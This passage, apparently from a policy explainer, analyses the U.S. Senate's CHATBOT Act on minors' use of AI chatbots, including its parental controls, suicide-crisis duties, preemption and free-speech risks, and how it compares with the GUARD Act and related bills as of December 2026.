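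The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) avoids this problem by covering anyone who makes an AI chatbot available to a user in the United States. If the committee borrowed that definition along with the crisis duties, the gap has narrowed. Otherwise, the CHATBOT Act would give a teenager who disclosed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT a right to a referral, but not one who disclosed them to My AI on Snapchat.

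The bill also contains no general duty of care, which is an obligation to take reasonable steps against any foreseeable harm. The August changes impose a similar duty for suicide and obscene material. They do not appear to cover eating disorders, drugs, delusions or emotional dependence, although Schiff named dependence among his reasons for the bill. The Kids Online Safety Act, which the committee approved the same day, does impose a duty of care, but Cruz described it as covering social media, games, messaging and video streaming.

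Neither version would do anything for adults, who are most of the people allegedly harmed in the suits against OpenAI. A company could comply fully with the bill without changing how its chatbot treats them, which was one of Matthew Raine's objections to parental controls. In August, eight civil-rights and technology groups made the wider complaint that the committee's bills set no enforceable rules on AI transparency, discrimination or personal data for people of all ages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

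### Enforcement and the existing lawsuits

The FTC would enforce the bill as it enforces its own rules against unfair or deceptive practices, and could seek civil penalties. State attorneys general could also sue in federal court for orders or damages on behalf of their residents. In the April version, they could sue only over the family account and parental consent requirements, not over the advertising ban. If the FTC sued a company first, the states would have to hold back from suing it over the same violation.

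The introduced text does not allow families to sue, although Nhando's May 2026 article in Tech Policy Press describes private lawsuits under the bill. The article also predates the crisis provisions, so its assessment does not cover them.

The families' existing suits rest on state law, and the bill should leave them intact. The April text overrides a state law only where the two conflict. A verdict that ChatGPT was defective would not normally conflict with the bill, because OpenAI could both offer family accounts and build a safer chatbot. The Raines also could not use the bill to prove their claim, because it would take effect a year after enactment and has no provision that applies to earlier conduct.

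The bill could help either side in future cases. A company that had followed it would tell the jury that it met the federal standard. Courts in most states treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence. A family could use a violation as evidence of negligence, even without a right to sue under the bill.

The state-law clause expressly preserves state laws that give greater protection to "children", which the bill defines as people under 13. Whether stricter state laws for teenagers survive would depend on the general rule about conflicts. If a state banned 16-year-olds from companion chatbots, a company might argue that Congress had decided to let them use the chatbots with a parent's permission. That argument should fail, because the company could obey both laws by turning the teenagers away, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding "teens" to the clause.

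A separate proposal poses a greater threat to state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models. The duty of care could protect adults too. The draft's effect on suits like the Raines' would depend on whether it overrode ordinary negligence and product-liability claims as well as AI-specific laws.

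### Privacy, autonomy and unsafe parents

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes the bill, citing privacy and teenagers' autonomy. Mullin (2026) published the group's objections in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* five days before the committee changed the text. The sponsors could reply that the bill lets parents choose to refuse consent, give it, or give it and open a family account.

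To relax a teenager's time limit or change other settings, a parent would have to open a family account, which would also give the parent access to the teenager's conversations. The April version of the bill also treats 17-year-olds the same as 13-year-olds. A better design would separate control over settings from access to transcripts, and reduce that access as the teenager grows up.

Access to transcripts is most dangerous for teenagers whose parents may harm them. A girl might ask a chatbot whether her father's behaviour counts as abuse, or a boy might write that he is gay in a home where that could get him thrown out. The April text lets parents see a full record and makes no exception for these cases. Emotional abuse is also linked to dependence on AI, so some of the teenagers who rely most on chatbots may have the most to fear from a parent reading their chats. The warnings in the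 August version carry a similar risk, because a warning that a teenager is suicidal could go to the person causing the crisis.

The usual answer is that most parents are not abusive, and that a suicidal teenager needs an adult to know. McBain and colleagues' survey gives the second point some support, since nearly two-thirds of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice had told nobody. But parents can learn of an emergency without being able to read everything their child writes. OpenAI's current alerts work this way, whatever their faults. Congress could also let a company contact another trusted adult, such as a school counsellor, when the conversation suggests the parent is dangerous.

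Monitoring could also backfire, because teenagers who know that a parent can read their chats may stop confiding in the supervised chatbot or move to one outside the bill's reach. The Government Accountability Office would have to report how many families adopt the accounts and how well the controls work, but neither measure would show which chatbots teenagers had switched to instead.

The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that companies would have to collect more sensitive data. The April text tries to prevent this by not requiring age checks or government identification, and by barring companies from using data they gather to comply for anything else. But a company that risks penalties for missing a minor has good reason to check everyone's age. It would also have to keep a complete record of each child's chats for the parent to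 read. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, minors' chats were among the assets it initially offered for sale.

### Would the rules work, and would they survive in court?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, opposes much of the legislation on chatbots and children. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that many bills copy ineffective ideas from social media policy, namely age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

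The CHATBOT Act does fairly well on those criteria. It relies on parental controls and does not ban minors or require age checks. Its rule on obscene material restricts content, but only narrowly, and its rule on suicide addresses a harm for which there is at least serious evidence. The criticism applies more to bills that would keep minors out altogether. Ambrose has faith in parental controls, but parents who do not know about a problem are unlikely to look for the settings.

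Free speech is a more serious legal risk. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and the majority doubted that a state could make young people get their parents' permission before hearing or saying things. A rule that a 17-year-old must get a parent's consent to open a ChatGPT account is open to the same objection. The sponsors could reply that they are regulating a product's design, and that it is unsettled whether a chatbot's output is speech. Judge Conway left that question open in Garcia's case. But a teenager's own messages to the chatbot are speech even if its output is not.

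Some parts of the bill would be easier to defend in court than others. Obscene material has no First Amendment protection, and Cruz reminded the committee that the Supreme Court had upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. Turning off rewards and notifications does not depend on what a chatbot writes, so those settings should be fairly easy to defend too. A ban on "facilitating suicidal ideation" is riskier if courts read it broadly, because it might deter companies from letting chatbots discuss a novel about suicide or a friend's death. A ban on "materially assisting" suicide is narrower and would be easier to uphold.

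Support for the bill crosses the usual political lines. The committee's list of 18 supporters includes the American Federation of Teachers, the American Counseling Association, the America First Policy Institute and Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. AASA, the school superintendents' association, generally supports the bill but is unwilling to endorse it formally before a vote of the full Senate, according to its *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Kids’ Online Safety Legislation* (2026).

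### The GUARD Act's ban on companions

Hawley's GUARD Act would take the decision away from parents. It would ban minors from using AI companions, require all chatbots to verify users' ages and allow prosecutors to charge companies for harming children, according to The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026). Nhando notes that companies could not rely on a self-reported date of birth, but could check government identification or use another reliable method.

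The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*. The bill then went to the full Senate on 11 May with its original text replaced (U.S. Senate, *GUARD Act*, 2026).

The GUARD Act would have protected Juliana better than the CHATBOT Act. If the age check had worked, she could not have talked to Hero, even if her parents had consented or had not noticed a request. The ban would also cover the many smaller companion platforms that have not closed open-ended chat to minors, as Character.AI has. Most of the companion platforms Brewster and colleagues tested had no age check.

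It is less clear that the GUARD Act would have helped Adam. OpenAI would have had to establish that he was 16, which would have settled whether it knew he was a minor. But the ban applies to companions, and OpenAI could argue that a chatbot for homework and general questions is not one. If a court agreed, Adam could have kept using ChatGPT, and his parents would have gained none of the controls in the CHATBOT Act.

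Age checks would also require adults to prove their age before using a chatbot, and some would have to hand over identification that hackers could steal. A ban would stop teenagers from using companion chatbots in ways that help them, although there is little evidence of lasting benefits. Congress could combine the two bills by banning companions for younger teenagers and requiring parental alerts on general-purpose chatbots, which would fit the two cases better than either bill alone.

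### The bills on privacy and online safety

The Youth AI Privacy Act, from Massachusetts Democrat Edward Markey, would fill some of the CHATBOT Act's gaps. It would ban all advertising to minors through chatbots, not only targeted advertising, and limit how long chatbots could remember minors' conversations. The committee approved it the same day and added whistleblower protections that Curtis and Schiff had proposed in the SAFE KIDS Act. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which ran the 2025 test of ChatGPT with invented teenagers, supports Markey's bill. The group says in *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right* that the bill would also stop companies from training AI models on children's data.

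Senators disagreed about how long a chatbot should remember its conversations with a child. Liu reports that Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer period, because a chatbot that remembers past lessons is more useful for learning a language. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory was risky for children. Both arguments have merit, and a rule could address both by letting a chatbot remember which French verbs a child finds difficult but not what the child wrote about a quarrel at home.

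The House has passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 7757*, 2026), under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the bill passed by 267 votes to 117 in late June, without the duty of care that senators call essential. The dispute over that duty mainly concerns social media, but it could hold up the CHATBOT Act because Cruz plans to negotiate with the House over children's online safety as a whole.

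### Lobbying by AI companies

Technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot laws to exempt some of their main products, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), which features Cynthia Montoya, Juliana's mother. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills across the states this year.

Google and Meta both have chatbots inside services that billions of people use for other purposes. The CHATBOT Act's "primary function" limit would exempt most of those services, which could matter more to the companies than how strict the rules are. That does not show that either company asked for the limit. The drafters may have wanted to spare every shop or newspaper with a chatbot on its website, but they could have exempted small or incidental chatbots without also exempting the largest platforms.

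OpenAI would not gain such an exemption, because ChatGPT is primarily a chatbot, but it still signalled approval of the bill's approach. Parental accounts would cost it far less than a ban on minors or liability for each harmful reply, and it already offers some of the controls. Its approval helps explain why the bereaved parents were suspicious of safeguards that companies find easy to accept, though it does not prove that the bill is weak.

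### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The CHATBOT Act has been pending before the full Senate since 5 August, and no vote appears to have taken place. If the Senate passes it, the House would still have to pass the same text.

Some senators hope to attach children's online safety measures to the defence policy bill that Congress passes nearly every year. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported on 17 November that a proposed Senate amendment to the defence bill includes a bill from Hawley and Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin. Their bill would let more victims of online sexual exploitation sue platforms. The report does not mention the CHATBOT Act.

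The day before, Hawley and Durbin had introduced another bill that would stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force cases into arbitration when a minor has been harmed online. Jane Doe says that Character.AI relied on terms her son supposedly accepted at 15. Depending on how the bill defines online harm, it could do more for a parent in her position than the CHATBOT Act.

The CHATBOT Act will lapse if it has not passed both chambers by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and take it back through committee.
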